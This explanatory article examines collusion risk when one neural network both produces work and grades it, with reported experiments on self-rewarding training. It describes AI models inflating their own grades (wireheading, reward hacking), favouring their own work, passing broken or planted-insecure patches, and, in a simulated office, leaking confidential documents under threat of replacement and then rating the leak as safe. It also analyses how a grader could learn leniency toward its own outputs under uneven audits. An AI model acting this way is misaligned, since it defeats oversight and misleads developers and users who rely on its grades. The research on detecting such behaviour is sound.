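# Collusion risks when one network acts and grades its own actions

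## How one network comes to act and to grade itself

In self-grading, a neural network produces a piece of work and the same network scores it. AI developers use this to train language models on tasks that no program can check, and to review what those models produce in daily use. It saves a great deal of human labour, but it creates a risk of collusion, in which the two roles behave so that bad work passes even though the grading role is meant to catch it. Collusion here does not imply intent. A network may pass its own bad work because it is lenient, because it cannot find the fault, or because training has rewarded it for passing work, and each cause needs a different remedy.

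A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. It might, for example, receive a bug report, write a patch, and then score the patch from 0 to 10. The same network is then both the actor that writes the patch and the grader that scores it. If it gives a broken patch a 9, the bug remains, and anyone relying on the score will think it was fixed.

### Weights, context and reward

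Training sets a network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The context is the text the network has to work from at a given moment, including the instructions, the bug report, the files it has opened, and whatever it has written so far. Two runs of the same weights in separate contexts share no memory, so a grader that starts from an empty context has no record of how the patch came about unless the developer supplies one. It still has all the habits and gaps in knowledge that come from the weights.

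In reinforcement learning, the network makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, the agent might write eight patches for one bug, and the update then favours the patches that scored above the group's average. A patch's actual quality affects the update only through its reward. If the rewards are systematically wrong, training teaches the agent to produce whatever they favour.

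Bug fixes are easy to grade because hidden tests that the agent can neither read nor edit can supply the reward. Such a test is an outside check, a measure of true quality that the network cannot influence. Literature reviews and advice on moral dilemmas have no test suite, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the conventional approach, in which the language model is the actor and a separate reward model, a verifier or human preferences supply the reward. The "critic" in that approach is a component that predicts the expected reward in order to steady the updates, but papers on self-grading often use the same word for the grader. In self-grading, the network that acts also supplies the reward.

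### What actor and grader share

| Arrangement | In the patch example | What actor and grader share | What still separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, separate contexts | A fresh run receives the patch and the scoring instructions | Knowledge, tastes and blind spots | The grader has no record of the actor's reasoning |
| Same conversation | The agent writes the patch and scores it in the same reply or the next one | The weights and the whole history of the work | Only the instruction to switch roles |
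| Frozen earlier copy as grader | Training changes the network that writes patches, while a copy saved beforehand scores them | The weights that the actor started from | Everything the actor has learned since |
| Grader updated together with the actor | Each training step changes the one network that does both jobs | The current weights and every change that training makes to them | The context, if the developer keeps it apart |

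Separating the contexts and freezing the grader are independent choices, so a frozen grader may also work in a fresh context. Context can affect the grades. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rate patches within the reply that produced them, in a later turn of the same conversation, and in a new context where the patch arrived in the user's message. The ratings tended to be more favorable when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own.

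Training cannot teach a frozen grader to pass bad patches, so the actor can exploit only what that grader already overrates. Joint updates can change both the actor and the grader. As part of a hypothesis about why reward schemes fail, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a grader and an actor that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

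### From Constitutional AI to current practice

Self-evaluation entered mainstream training in 2022, when Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI. The model answered a prompt, criticised its answer against a written list of principles, and revised it. The developers then trained the model on the revisions. In a later stage, an AI judge replaced human annotators in comparing answers to provide the reward signal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) lists Constitutional AI among the techniques that have made self-evaluation central to training.

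Weizhe Yuan and colleagues went further in 2024 with *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which the network being trained scores each candidate response itself, and that score becomes the reward. Later researchers have treated this as a standard baseline. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts it by using a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the judge. The copy receives the question, the evidence and the proposed response, but not the true answer, and judges whether the response is correct.

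Joint updating has since been used in commercial-scale training. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks with checkable answers. For tasks that are hard to verify, it abandoned the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, and had the actor judge outputs against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Reinforcement learning then improved judging and producing together, because "the actor network natively functions as the GRM", the generative reward model. DeepSeek did this while training specialists for particular domains, and later distilled more than ten of them into a single model. DeepSeek reports that the method gives highly robust scores with only a small and varied set of human annotations. For a task such as judging an essay, those annotations seem to be the main thing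 tying the grades to anything outside the network. An earlier DeepSeek model, DeepSeekMath-V2, writes and scores mathematical proofs under a scheme that rewards finding faults.

*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes SCORE, a research system that likewise runs two roles on one set of weights but rewards them separately. The solver is rewarded for the quality of its research reports. The evaluator selects the criteria and receives more reward for those that make the solver's behaviour stable and reproducible. Stability is a sensible goal, but it doesn't guarantee correctness, because a solver can make the same mistake every time.

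Other developers keep more distance between the roles. At Apple and Johns Hopkins University, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, set out to improve a model's safety without a stronger model or curated data. Their starting model, Qwen 3.6-27B, wrote the training dilemmas and the rubrics, checked both, and then graded the learner's responses in separate calls that excluded the learner's private reasoning. The starting model serves as judge throughout, which implies a frozen grader. The reward was a product,

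$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} \cdot R_{\text{spec}},$$

where $R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the share of rubric items that the judge found satisfied and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the share of sections that the response respected in a "Model Spec", a document stating how the model should behave. A response that met four of five rubric items and all eight sections of the spec would earn 0.8.

The results favour the method. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, reinforcement learning with the full reward lowered the harm score from 22.6 to 14.9, but training on the spec grade alone raised it to 26.7. In a pilot test for one of the comparison methods, the spec judge passed every sampled response that the model had written with the spec in view, so Zhang and colleagues left out the filtering step. The responses may all have been good, but a lenient grader could also have passed them all. Distinguishing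 these possibilities requires a measure from outside the loop, such as AgentHarm in the main experiment.

Where an outside check exists, developers can combine it with the self-grade. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that reasons about sound, and a copy of the actor's weights compares candidate lines of reasoning in pairs. The total reward is the reward for the right outcome plus a weighted self-grade. The outcome reward keeps accuracy in the objective. When two lines of reasoning earn the same outcome reward, only the self-grade separates them, so a bias in it would go uncorrected.

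Self-grading is now a product feature too. In a service Anthropic sells, an agent drafts a document, a grader checks it against the customer's rubric, and the agent revises until the draft passes or reaches a cap on revisions. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) write in *Outcomes*, Anthropic's guide to the feature, that the platform starts a fresh grader after each draft "with the same model and tools as the writer". According to Anthropic's documentation, *Define outcomes*, the grader has a separate context so that the agent's implementation choices don't influence it.

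In the guide's worked example, a brief on the economics of electric-car charging, the grader rejected two drafts before passing the third. In one, it found that the writer had cited a press release, filed with the US securities regulator, instead of the annual or quarterly report the rubric required. The guide warns that "the default failure mode is a grader that approves everything", and attributes the successful catches to a rubric that forced the grader to open the sources. An Anthropic engineering post on building whole applications with Claude, its language model, describes using both forms of grading together. The coding agent evaluated its own work at the end of each stretch, and a separate evaluator then clicked through the running program. Using a separate evaluator helped considerably, though it still tended to be generous and needed several rounds of tuning.

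At OpenAI, an automated reviewer comments on every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code). According to the summary of Trębacz's (2025) talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model, and more than 80 per cent of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive. That figure measures whether developers liked the comments they received, so it provides little information about faults the reviewer did not comment on. The company's blog post of the same title, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), starts from the premise that nobody can assume code-generating systems are trustworthy or correct, and treats review as one of several monitors.

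Collusion has different effects in product review and in training because only training changes the network's weights. In product review, a lenient grade lets one bad patch through but doesn't affect how the network writes later ones, unless the developer trains on the record of the review. During training, a lenient grade is a reward, so the next version of the actor is more likely to write that kind of patch.

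### Error, reward hacking, wireheading and collusion

A grader may give a broken patch a score of 9 for several reasons. The simplest is that it examined the patch as instructed and missed the fault. This kind of error can happen without any reward being involved, and a more capable grader would solve the problem.

Reward hacking is a product of training. In Wang and colleagues' terms, developers want some true objective $r^{\star}$ but can only train on a proxy $\tilde{r}$, and reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that score well on $\tilde{r}$ but do worse on $r^{\star}$. For example, a coding agent is hacking its reward if it learns to write long, confident explanations to accompany weak patches because graders like them. The reward is a poor measure of what the developers wanted, even though it works as designed.

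Wireheading means gaining reward by controlling how reward is measured instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting class it as a subset of reward hacking and argue that it needs its own remedy. A better description of the goal helps against ordinary reward hacking, but wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot come to control its reward signal. An agent is wireheading if it rewrites the file where its score is kept, or if its self-assigned score is its reward and it learns to write 10 every time. When generating training tasks, Zhang and colleagues prevented the first kind by recording verdicts outside the agent's workspace and giving its command line no access to the judging models. These measures stop tampering but do not correct a grader that is too generous.

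Collusion can overlap with these categories because it describes how the two roles relate, whatever the cause. An agent that always awards itself a 10 is both wireheading and colluding. Honest error is not collusion, since the grader is doing its assigned job badly. It is hard to tell collusion from honest error by looking at one score. It helps to test whether the same weights can find the fault when nothing indicates who wrote the patch. If they can, inability does not explain the passing grade. Khullar and colleagues similarly distinguish the leniency they measured from the older worry that scheming AI systems might deliberately cover for one another. They think the two are unlikely to share a cause, but the consequence for anyone relying on the monitor is much the same.

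### Five routes to a false pass

- The grader can inflate the grade, scoring everything high whatever its quality. Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average true quality on the same scale. If an agent gives its patches 0.9 on average and hidden tests show that 60 per cent of them work, inflation is 0.3.
- It can favour its own work. This covers self-preference, choosing its own patch over another model's, which does harm when its own is worse. It also covers self-attribution bias, the kinder rating of an unchanged patch that the conversation presents as the grader's own.
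- It can share the error. If the network misunderstands how a library handles dates, the actor writes the bug and the grader, with the same misunderstanding, finds nothing wrong.
- It can approve a copy in return: one copy passes another's bad patch, and the other does likewise. Recognising the work as a copy's would be enough, with no message between them.
- It can respond to a passing signal, a feature of the actor's output that raises the grade without making the work better and that people do not recognise as doing so. Sheer length does not qualify, because people know that graders overrate it and can correct for it.

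Signalling is the hardest route to collusion to start because it alone needs a code, a feature that means "pass this" only because both roles use it that way. The actor gains nothing from producing the feature until the grader rewards it, but the grader can't reward it until the actor produces it. This is a real obstacle for two separately trained networks. It may be a smaller one when the same weights do both jobs, because any odd association the network already has between a phrase and good work is present in both roles from the start.

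## What training rewards when the grade comes from inside

Suppose the coding agent reads a bug report $x$, writes a patch $y$, and writes a grade $g$ between 0 and 1 that serves as its reward. Training can raise the reward by improving the patches or by making the grades more generous. A given grade produces the same reward either way, so the reward doesn't favour better patches over more generous grades.

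### Two ways to raise a grade

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$. The chance that it produces a particular patch followed by a particular grade is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y, g \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(g \mid x, y).$$

Let $r_\theta(x,y)$ be the average grade the network gives to patch $y$ over many gradings. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r_\theta(x,y)$. The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule splits the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, into two parts:

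$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\sum_y r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{answer term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)}_{\text{grading term}}.$$

The answer term makes highly graded patches more likely, holding the grades fixed, while the grading term raises the grades, holding the patches fixed. If a frozen copy with weights $\phi$ does the grading, its grades $r_\phi(x,y)$ do not depend on $\theta$, so the grading term is zero.

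A toy version shows when leniency is most tempting. Say a share $a$ of the agent's patches work, and the grader passes all of those plus a share $f$ of the broken ones. A pass earns 1, so the expected reward is

$$J = a + (1-a)f.$$

A small increase in $a$ raises the reward by $1-f$ times the increase, and a small increase in $f$ raises it by $1-a$ times the increase. For an agent that fixes 20 per cent of bugs and passes 30 per cent of its broken patches, one more percentage point of working patches adds 0.7 points to the reward, while one more percentage point of leniency adds 0.8. As $f$ approaches 1, the benefit of writing better patches shrinks to zero. An agent that fixes 95 per cent of bugs gains very little from leniency. The formula leaves out how easily training can change each quantity. This difference probably favours leniency further, because giving a higher grade is easier than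 fixing a bug.

GRPO compares each attempt's grade with the group average, but this does not remove the grading term. If one attempt in a group ends with a grade of 0.9 and the others with 0.6, the update makes the 0.9 more likely, even if all the patches are equally bad. This effect stops only when every grade in the group is the same.

Some training methods use a live grader but treat its grade as a fixed number and adjust only the probability of the answer. The grades can still drift, because the same weights produce both the answers and the grades.

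### Frozen and live graders in practice

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split and calls it gradient coupling. The team trained Cohere's Command R7B model to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The reward came from the model's own yes-or-no verdicts on a checklist, and the program served only as an outside check. The model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, fell from 73.9 per cent to 55.1 per cent by step 400. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to "always-yes collapse", in which the grader approves almost every item and the reward rises while the work gets worse.

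Dash and colleagues also tried the starting model as a fixed grader. After 200 steps the score was 73.8 per cent, about where it began. When a larger outside model graded from the same checklists, the score reached 84.0 per cent. The runs differ in length, so the comparison with the collapsed run is rough, but it suggests that freezing a weak grader can prevent collapse without improving the model. Self-grading raised the score to 77.0 per cent once they added labelled grading examples and a penalty for over-approval.

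An actor can still exploit a frozen grader by changing its answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used the model's confidence as its reward. The measure, self-certainty, is higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next words. It plays the same role in training as a written grade. When a frozen copy computed the score, the actor learned at around step 100 to append an already-solved problem to its answer. This raised the average confidence, and accuracy collapsed.

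When the model being trained computed the confidence score itself, the trick did not appear and training stayed stable. That version left out the grading term because it used confidence only to decide which answers to reinforce. Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights to raise the confidence score directly, which amounts to following the grading term. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

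The stability of the live version seems to depend on the model and on when training stops. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models trained on the same live reward all improved early and then declined. In the reported runs for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on validation problems fell to zero while self-certainty rose, so omitting the grading term does not ensure that a live score reflects accuracy.

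An experiment by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, isolates the drift. In the method they studied, the model ranks its own answers and then trains on its preferences, so no update directly rewards a generous grade. Let $L_{\text{answer}}$ be the loss that training reduces and $L_{\text{grade}}$ a measure of how badly the model grades. A small step of size $\eta$ on the answers changes the grading loss by approximately

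$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{answer}}, \nabla L_{\text{grade}} \rangle.$$

If the gradients for answering and grading point in broadly the same direction, learning to answer also improves grading. But if wrong grades corrupt the answer gradient so much that it opposes the grading gradient, each step makes the grader worse, and the next round of training uses that worse grader.

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a safety task, with GPT-5 as the reference judge. They flipped some of the model's correct grades until its grades agreed with GPT-5's only 72.1 per cent of the time. Two runs made the same first update on those grades, then one continued with a live grader, which changed as the model trained, and the other with a frozen grader. By the third round, answer quality had fallen a further 12.8 points with the live grader and 0.1 points with the frozen one. With agreement cut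 to 17.0 per cent, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Since both runs had learned from the same bad grades, most of the later damage in the live runs came from changes in the grader.

Without the flipped grades, three rounds of self-grading raised this model's answer quality from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent, so a live grader can help when it starts out accurate. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started with 71.8 per cent agreement with GPT-5, and even ordinary self-grading lowered its answer quality from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent. When Zhu and colleagues halved the part of each update that would have shifted the model's verdicts on a small set of test answers, quality ended at 84.4 per cent, which is good evidence that the shared weights caused much of the decline.

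### Wireheading as the best available policy

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies the equivalent in artificial agents using causal influence diagrams, which map what an agent can affect and what it has an incentive to affect. An agent's implemented reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. Wireheading is tampering with that program or its output. The agent can also influence how the program is updated, which the paper calls feedback tampering.

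A jointly trained self-grader can do both, because it produces the output of its own reward function and any training step may change how it grades. The 2019 analysis leaves open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to tamper with its reward. The grading term doesn't require such reasoning, because ordinary training raises the grade even if the network doesn't represent the fact that grades become rewards.

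Africa and Ting state the incentive as a formal result. Their model separates the intended reward $R^*$, which depends on the true state, from the implemented reward $\tilde{R}$, which depends only on the observation. A task-focused action can change the observation only by changing the true state. In their self-grading decision process, an action is a pair $(y, g)$ of an answer and a grade, and $\tilde{R} = g$, so the agent sets the observation directly.

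Their dominance lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, $a_w$, is always available and always earns an expected reward of 1, while every task-focused action earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Future rewards shrink by a factor $\gamma$ per step, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Taking $a_w$ forever earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible total. An agent that starts with a task-focused action $a$ can do no better than this from the second step on, and on the first step it earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ instead of 1. Therefore

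$$Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; Q^*(s,a_w) - (1 - r_{\text{task}}),$$

and because $r_{\text{task}}$ is below 1, the task-focused action is always worse.

If honest grading earns at most 0.6 on average, awarding the top grade gains at least 0.4 at every step.

The lemma is correct, but it constrains only the grade. The pair $(y, 1)$ earns the same reward whether $y$ is excellent or nonsense, so an optimal agent might still do good work. The lemma also describes the best policy under the implemented reward, which training does not always find.

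In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents in a grid world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for relieving simulated needs, and some had an extra action that reset those needs directly. An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in total, and on each of the 200 layouts Metoyer sampled, at least one route that solved the task earned more. Tampering with the needs at the expense of the task was therefore never optimal on those layouts. Yet agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

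The failed agents continued to act almost at random, so the easy reward seems to have stopped them from learning the task at all. A penalty of 0.1 per use of the reset action restored learning in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. A penalty for tampering can therefore be too small to work, although these specific values do not apply to a pretrained language model, because these agents learned from scratch.

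### Grade inflation in two language models

Africa and Ting tested their prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised each news article in one sentence. ROUGE scored the summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the self-grading conditions, the model wrote an answer and then a grade, and the update adjusted the probabilities of both. The grading term was therefore fully active whenever the grade set the reward.

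| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Result on summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The outside check | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Honest | Yes | The outside check | Grade inflation about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | Reward about 0.95, accuracy about 0.05, grade inflation about 0.92 |

The figures for reward and accuracy come from Llama. The most informative comparison is between Honest and Selfgrade, because both use the same prompts and differ only in whether the grade controls the reward. In the Honest condition, the reward is the same whatever grade the model writes, so on average training pushes the grade neither up nor down. The inflation in that condition, about 0.55, is overconfidence that the reward did not cause. Letting the grade control the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation.

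That difference between conditions is more trustworthy than the level of overconfidence measured in either one. A good one-sentence summary can get a low ROUGE score because it shares few words with the reference. Some of the apparent overconfidence in the Honest condition may therefore come from comparing grades with a harsh scale. But both conditions use the same scale, so it doesn't explain the gap between them well.

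Inflation was smaller on the film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. On the reviews and the arithmetic, the Honest models showed almost no inflation, or graded themselves too low. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed payoff more attractive because the expected reward from honest work is lower. The toy formula also predicts more inflation on hard tasks, since the gain from leniency is $1-a$, which is largest when the actor usually fails. Summarisation was the most ambiguous task and also had low accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

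Llama mostly abandoned the task when its own grade was the reward. Mistral inflated its grades but still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic. Africa and Ting conclude that a capable model may pursue reward both by doing the task and by inflating its grade, which the lemma allows.

The study tested only two models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three short tasks. Larger models might resist inflating their grades, or might do it more subtly. The behaviour is also the simplest form of wireheading, in which the model openly writes a high number, and anyone who compares its grades with an outside check will notice. Africa and Ting warn, though they did not test this, that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades even when those grades do not set its reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy it.

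### When a passing signal would pay better

A network that can simply inflate its grades has no obvious reason to learn a more elaborate scheme, such as marking some bad work with a signal that tells the grader to pass it. The signal lets the grader fail all other bad work, but this is only useful if strictness is rewarded, usually because someone penalises false passes.

An illustration with invented numbers makes the condition precise. Let every false pass, meaning a bad answer that the grader approves, earn the network 1, and let a rejected answer earn nothing. An auditor compares a share $q$ of the approved answers with an outside check, and each false pass that the auditor finds costs the network $c$. The expected payoff from passing a bad answer is then

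$$1 - qc,$$

so leniency pays whenever $qc$ is below 1. With $q = 5\%$ and $c = 10$, a false pass is worth $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$, and training favours leniency despite the audits. With $c = 30$ it is worth $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and training favours strictness. At a 5 per cent audit rate the penalty must exceed 20 to deter leniency.

A signal adds nothing as long as the auditor samples all approved answers at the same rate. When $c = 10$, the grader does best by passing everything, so marking particular answers is pointless. When $c = 30$, a false pass loses 0.5 on average with or without a mark, because the mark doesn't change the chance of an audit.

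Audits may well be uneven in practice. An auditor needs answers of known quality, and the easiest source is existing collections of already-ranked answers by people or other models. If the audits use only those collections, $q$ is zero for the network's own outputs. With $c = 30$, passing its own bad answer is then worth $+1$, while passing another author's bad answer is worth $-0.5$.

Suppose the grader receives ten bad answers, two from its own network and eight from other authors. Passing all ten earns 10 but carries an expected penalty of $8 \times 1.5 = 12$, for a net loss of 2. Rejecting all ten earns nothing. Passing only the network's own two earns 2, and the audit finds no false passes. Training therefore rewards the grader for telling the two groups apart.

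At least one published training scheme, *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), checks its grader in this uneven way. It trains a single model both to answer and to grade. When the model grades answers from five existing preference datasets, its reward depends on how well its ranking matches the known one. When it answers open-ended instructions, it scores its own answers, and nothing outside the network checks those scores.

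Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the method had a reported score of 44.84 on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judges the answers, against 42.24 for training with a separate reward model. This is some evidence that the answers improved. A version trained on ranked answers and self-scored instructions also did slightly better than the separate reward model on RewardBench, a test of grading, scoring 84.70 against 83.55. But RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, so, like the training data, it leaves out the model's current answers and could not show whether the model grades them more leniently.

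URPO gives the model less incentive to grade leniently than the illustration does. The update uses the model's own scores to reinforce its answers but does not reward it for writing high scores, so the grading term is absent. Scores also matter only relative to others in the same group, so raising them all equally gains nothing. The model could still become lenient through the shared weights, as it could in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

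Checks can vary by more than who wrote the answer. For example, hidden tests might cover one programming language and not another. The grader can see which language a patch uses, so it could be lenient in the unchecked one without any help from the actor. A signal from the actor is useful only when the difference in audit risk depends on something the grader can't otherwise detect, such as who wrote an unsigned answer presented in a fresh context.

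The illustration also assumes that every false pass brings the network the same gain. In that case, learning a signal that identifies the author helps the network only if the audit checks authors unevenly. An auditor can remove that advantage by including the network's own recent outputs at the same rate and in the same format as everyone else's. If the network gained only from its own answers, telling authors apart could help it even under an even audit, because passing other authors' bad work would risk a penalty and bring no gain.

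Even an uneven check does not make a private code the likely result, because neither role gains from a code until the other uses it. But a network's ordinary style is already in everything it writes. If the grader can recognise that style even slightly better than chance, training can immediately reward extra leniency towards it, without any change in how the actor writes.

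## Why models grade their own work more kindly

Language models can often recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could tell its own text from other authors', an ability called self-recognition. When they trained models to recognise their own text better, the models also favoured it more, a bias called self-preference. A grader therefore has some of the information it would need to be lenient towards its own network's work, even if nobody tells it who wrote the work.

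To measure self-preference, experimenters show a model two answers to the same question, one of them its own, and count how often it chooses its own. But the model might choose its own answer because that answer is better. Experiments on self-attribution bias avoid this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only how the conversation presents it, so any difference in the grade must come from the presentation.

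### Recognition or familiarity

The link with self-recognition suggests that a grader identifies its own text and rewards it for that reason. Later in 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a simpler explanation based on perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a model. For a text $y$ of $n$ words,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big),$$

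where $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the ones before it. If every word has a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if every word has a probability of one in twenty, it is 20.

A model writes by choosing words it considers likely, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. Wataoka and colleagues found that models give higher scores to low-perplexity text, whether or not they wrote it. If this explains self-preference, a model can favour its own text without recognising it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in 2025 that models also favour the output of related models, which fits this explanation if related models write alike.

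The two explanations predict different mistakes. A grader that rewards its own text would overrate only patches written by its own network, whereas one that rewards familiar text would overrate any conventional-looking patch, including a person's, and might mark down an unusual patch that works.

Familiarity is also the more serious problem in training. GRPO compares a network's attempts only with one another, so an equal bonus for all of them has no effect. But a bonus for familiar text raises the scores of the more predictable attempts, and training would reinforce them.

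### Deserved and harmful preference

A good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers to separate deserved from harmful self-preference.

Consider only pairs in which one answer is right and the other is wrong. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which the model's own answer is the right one. Let $L$ be the rate at which it chooses its own answer when that answer is right, and $H$ the rate when it is wrong. The model then chooses its own answer in a share

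$$aL + (1-a)H$$

of all pairs. Suppose a strong model has $a = 0.8$, $L = 0.95$ and $H = 0.4$. It chooses its own answer 84 per cent of the time, and a perfect judge would do so 80 per cent of the time. The overall rate looks almost ideal, yet two in five of the model's wrong answers beat a correct rival.

$H$ is therefore the figure to monitor. According to Khullar and colleagues' summary, Chen and colleagues found that self-preference causes grading failures disproportionately when the model is wrong. But even $H$ combines self-preference with repeated error. A model that got a question wrong may make the same mistake when grading, and would then choose its original answer whoever had written it.

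### Style and shared belief

A 2026 experiment tried to separate these causes by editing the answers. It used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with known correct answers. Each model first chose an option and gave a reason for it. Later, as judge, it saw the passage, the question, its own answer and another model's answer, and exactly one of the two answers was correct. The experimenters counted it as harmful self-preference when the judge picked its own wrong answer over the other model's correct one.

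Researchers first replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges became less likely to recognise the answer as theirs, and more likely to choose the correct rival answer when their own was wrong. The edit should barely change the meaning, so the result suggests that some of the harmful preference depended on wording.

Clumsy synonyms could have had the same effect by making the answer worse. To check, the experimenters showed edited and unedited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. Those judges changed their choices less than judges grading their own work. Ratings by OpenAI's o3 model and by human readers also indicated that the edits did little damage.

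An edit that reduces a judge's harmful preference for its own answers might also make it reject those answers when they are correct. When the experimenters counted both the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the pairs where it was correct, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges. By contrast, they say, recent methods that adjust a network's internal activity risk reversing about half of the judge's correct choices.

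The second edit was meant to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words. Harmful self-preference and self-recognition both increased, although harmful self-preference should have disappeared if style were its only cause.

The experimenters attribute this to what they call shared belief. Once both answers are in the same style, they differ mainly in what they claim, and the judge chooses the claim it agrees with. In the harmful cases this is always the wrong one, because the judge itself gave that answer. Another possible explanation is that a judge might weaken an argument it disagrees with when rewriting it, which would also make the rival's answer lose more often.

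In a further test, the experimenters tried to separate the effects of style and belief by swapping the explanations. The judge's chosen option came with the rival's reasoning, and the rival's option came with the judge's. The three stronger models were more willing to accept the rival's correct option when it came with their own explanation. Because stronger models may also write better explanations, the experimenters repeated the comparison using only rivals that wrote good ones. The effect was smaller but remained.

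Agreement with the answer also affected the judges' decisions. The larger models tended to keep an option they had correctly chosen even when a weaker model supplied a poorer argument for it. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 did so in more than half of the cases.

Disguising the actor's style can therefore remove only part of the problem, because any mistaken belief remains in both roles.

### The same patch presented as the model's own

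Self-attribution bias appears even when the text being graded doesn't change. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the three formats introduced earlier: grading in a fresh context (baseline), in a later turn of the same conversation (previous-turn), and in the reply that produced the patch (same-turn).

The patches came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with test suites that show whether a fix works. Khullar and colleagues selected issues that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve, so that plausible but broken patches would be common. For each patch $i$ they computed

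$$\Delta(i) = r_{\text{self}}(i) - r_{\text{base}}(i),$$

the rating when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own, minus the baseline rating.

A grader with a positive $\Delta$ can still be useful. If every rating rose by two points, the order of the patches would stay the same, and a developer could raise the pass mark by two. A better measure of the damage is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

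When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means that in every 100 comparisons between a working and a broken patch, it rated the broken one higher about once at baseline, 8 times in the previous-turn format and 11 times in the same-turn format. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so a higher pass mark would not fully correct the problem. If such ratings were used as rewards, training would sometimes reinforce a broken patch over a working one.

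The bias also affected security decisions. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that were made to look like notes from its maintainers and encouraged insecure programming. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model reads text containing instructions that its user never gave. They kept only the cases in which the model had followed the comments and written a vulnerable patch, so approving a patch was always the wrong decision. In one setting, self-attribution made the grader five times as likely to approve such a patch.

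Some individual ratings changed far more than the averages. In a simulated office, models under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a real disclosure a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 at baseline, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

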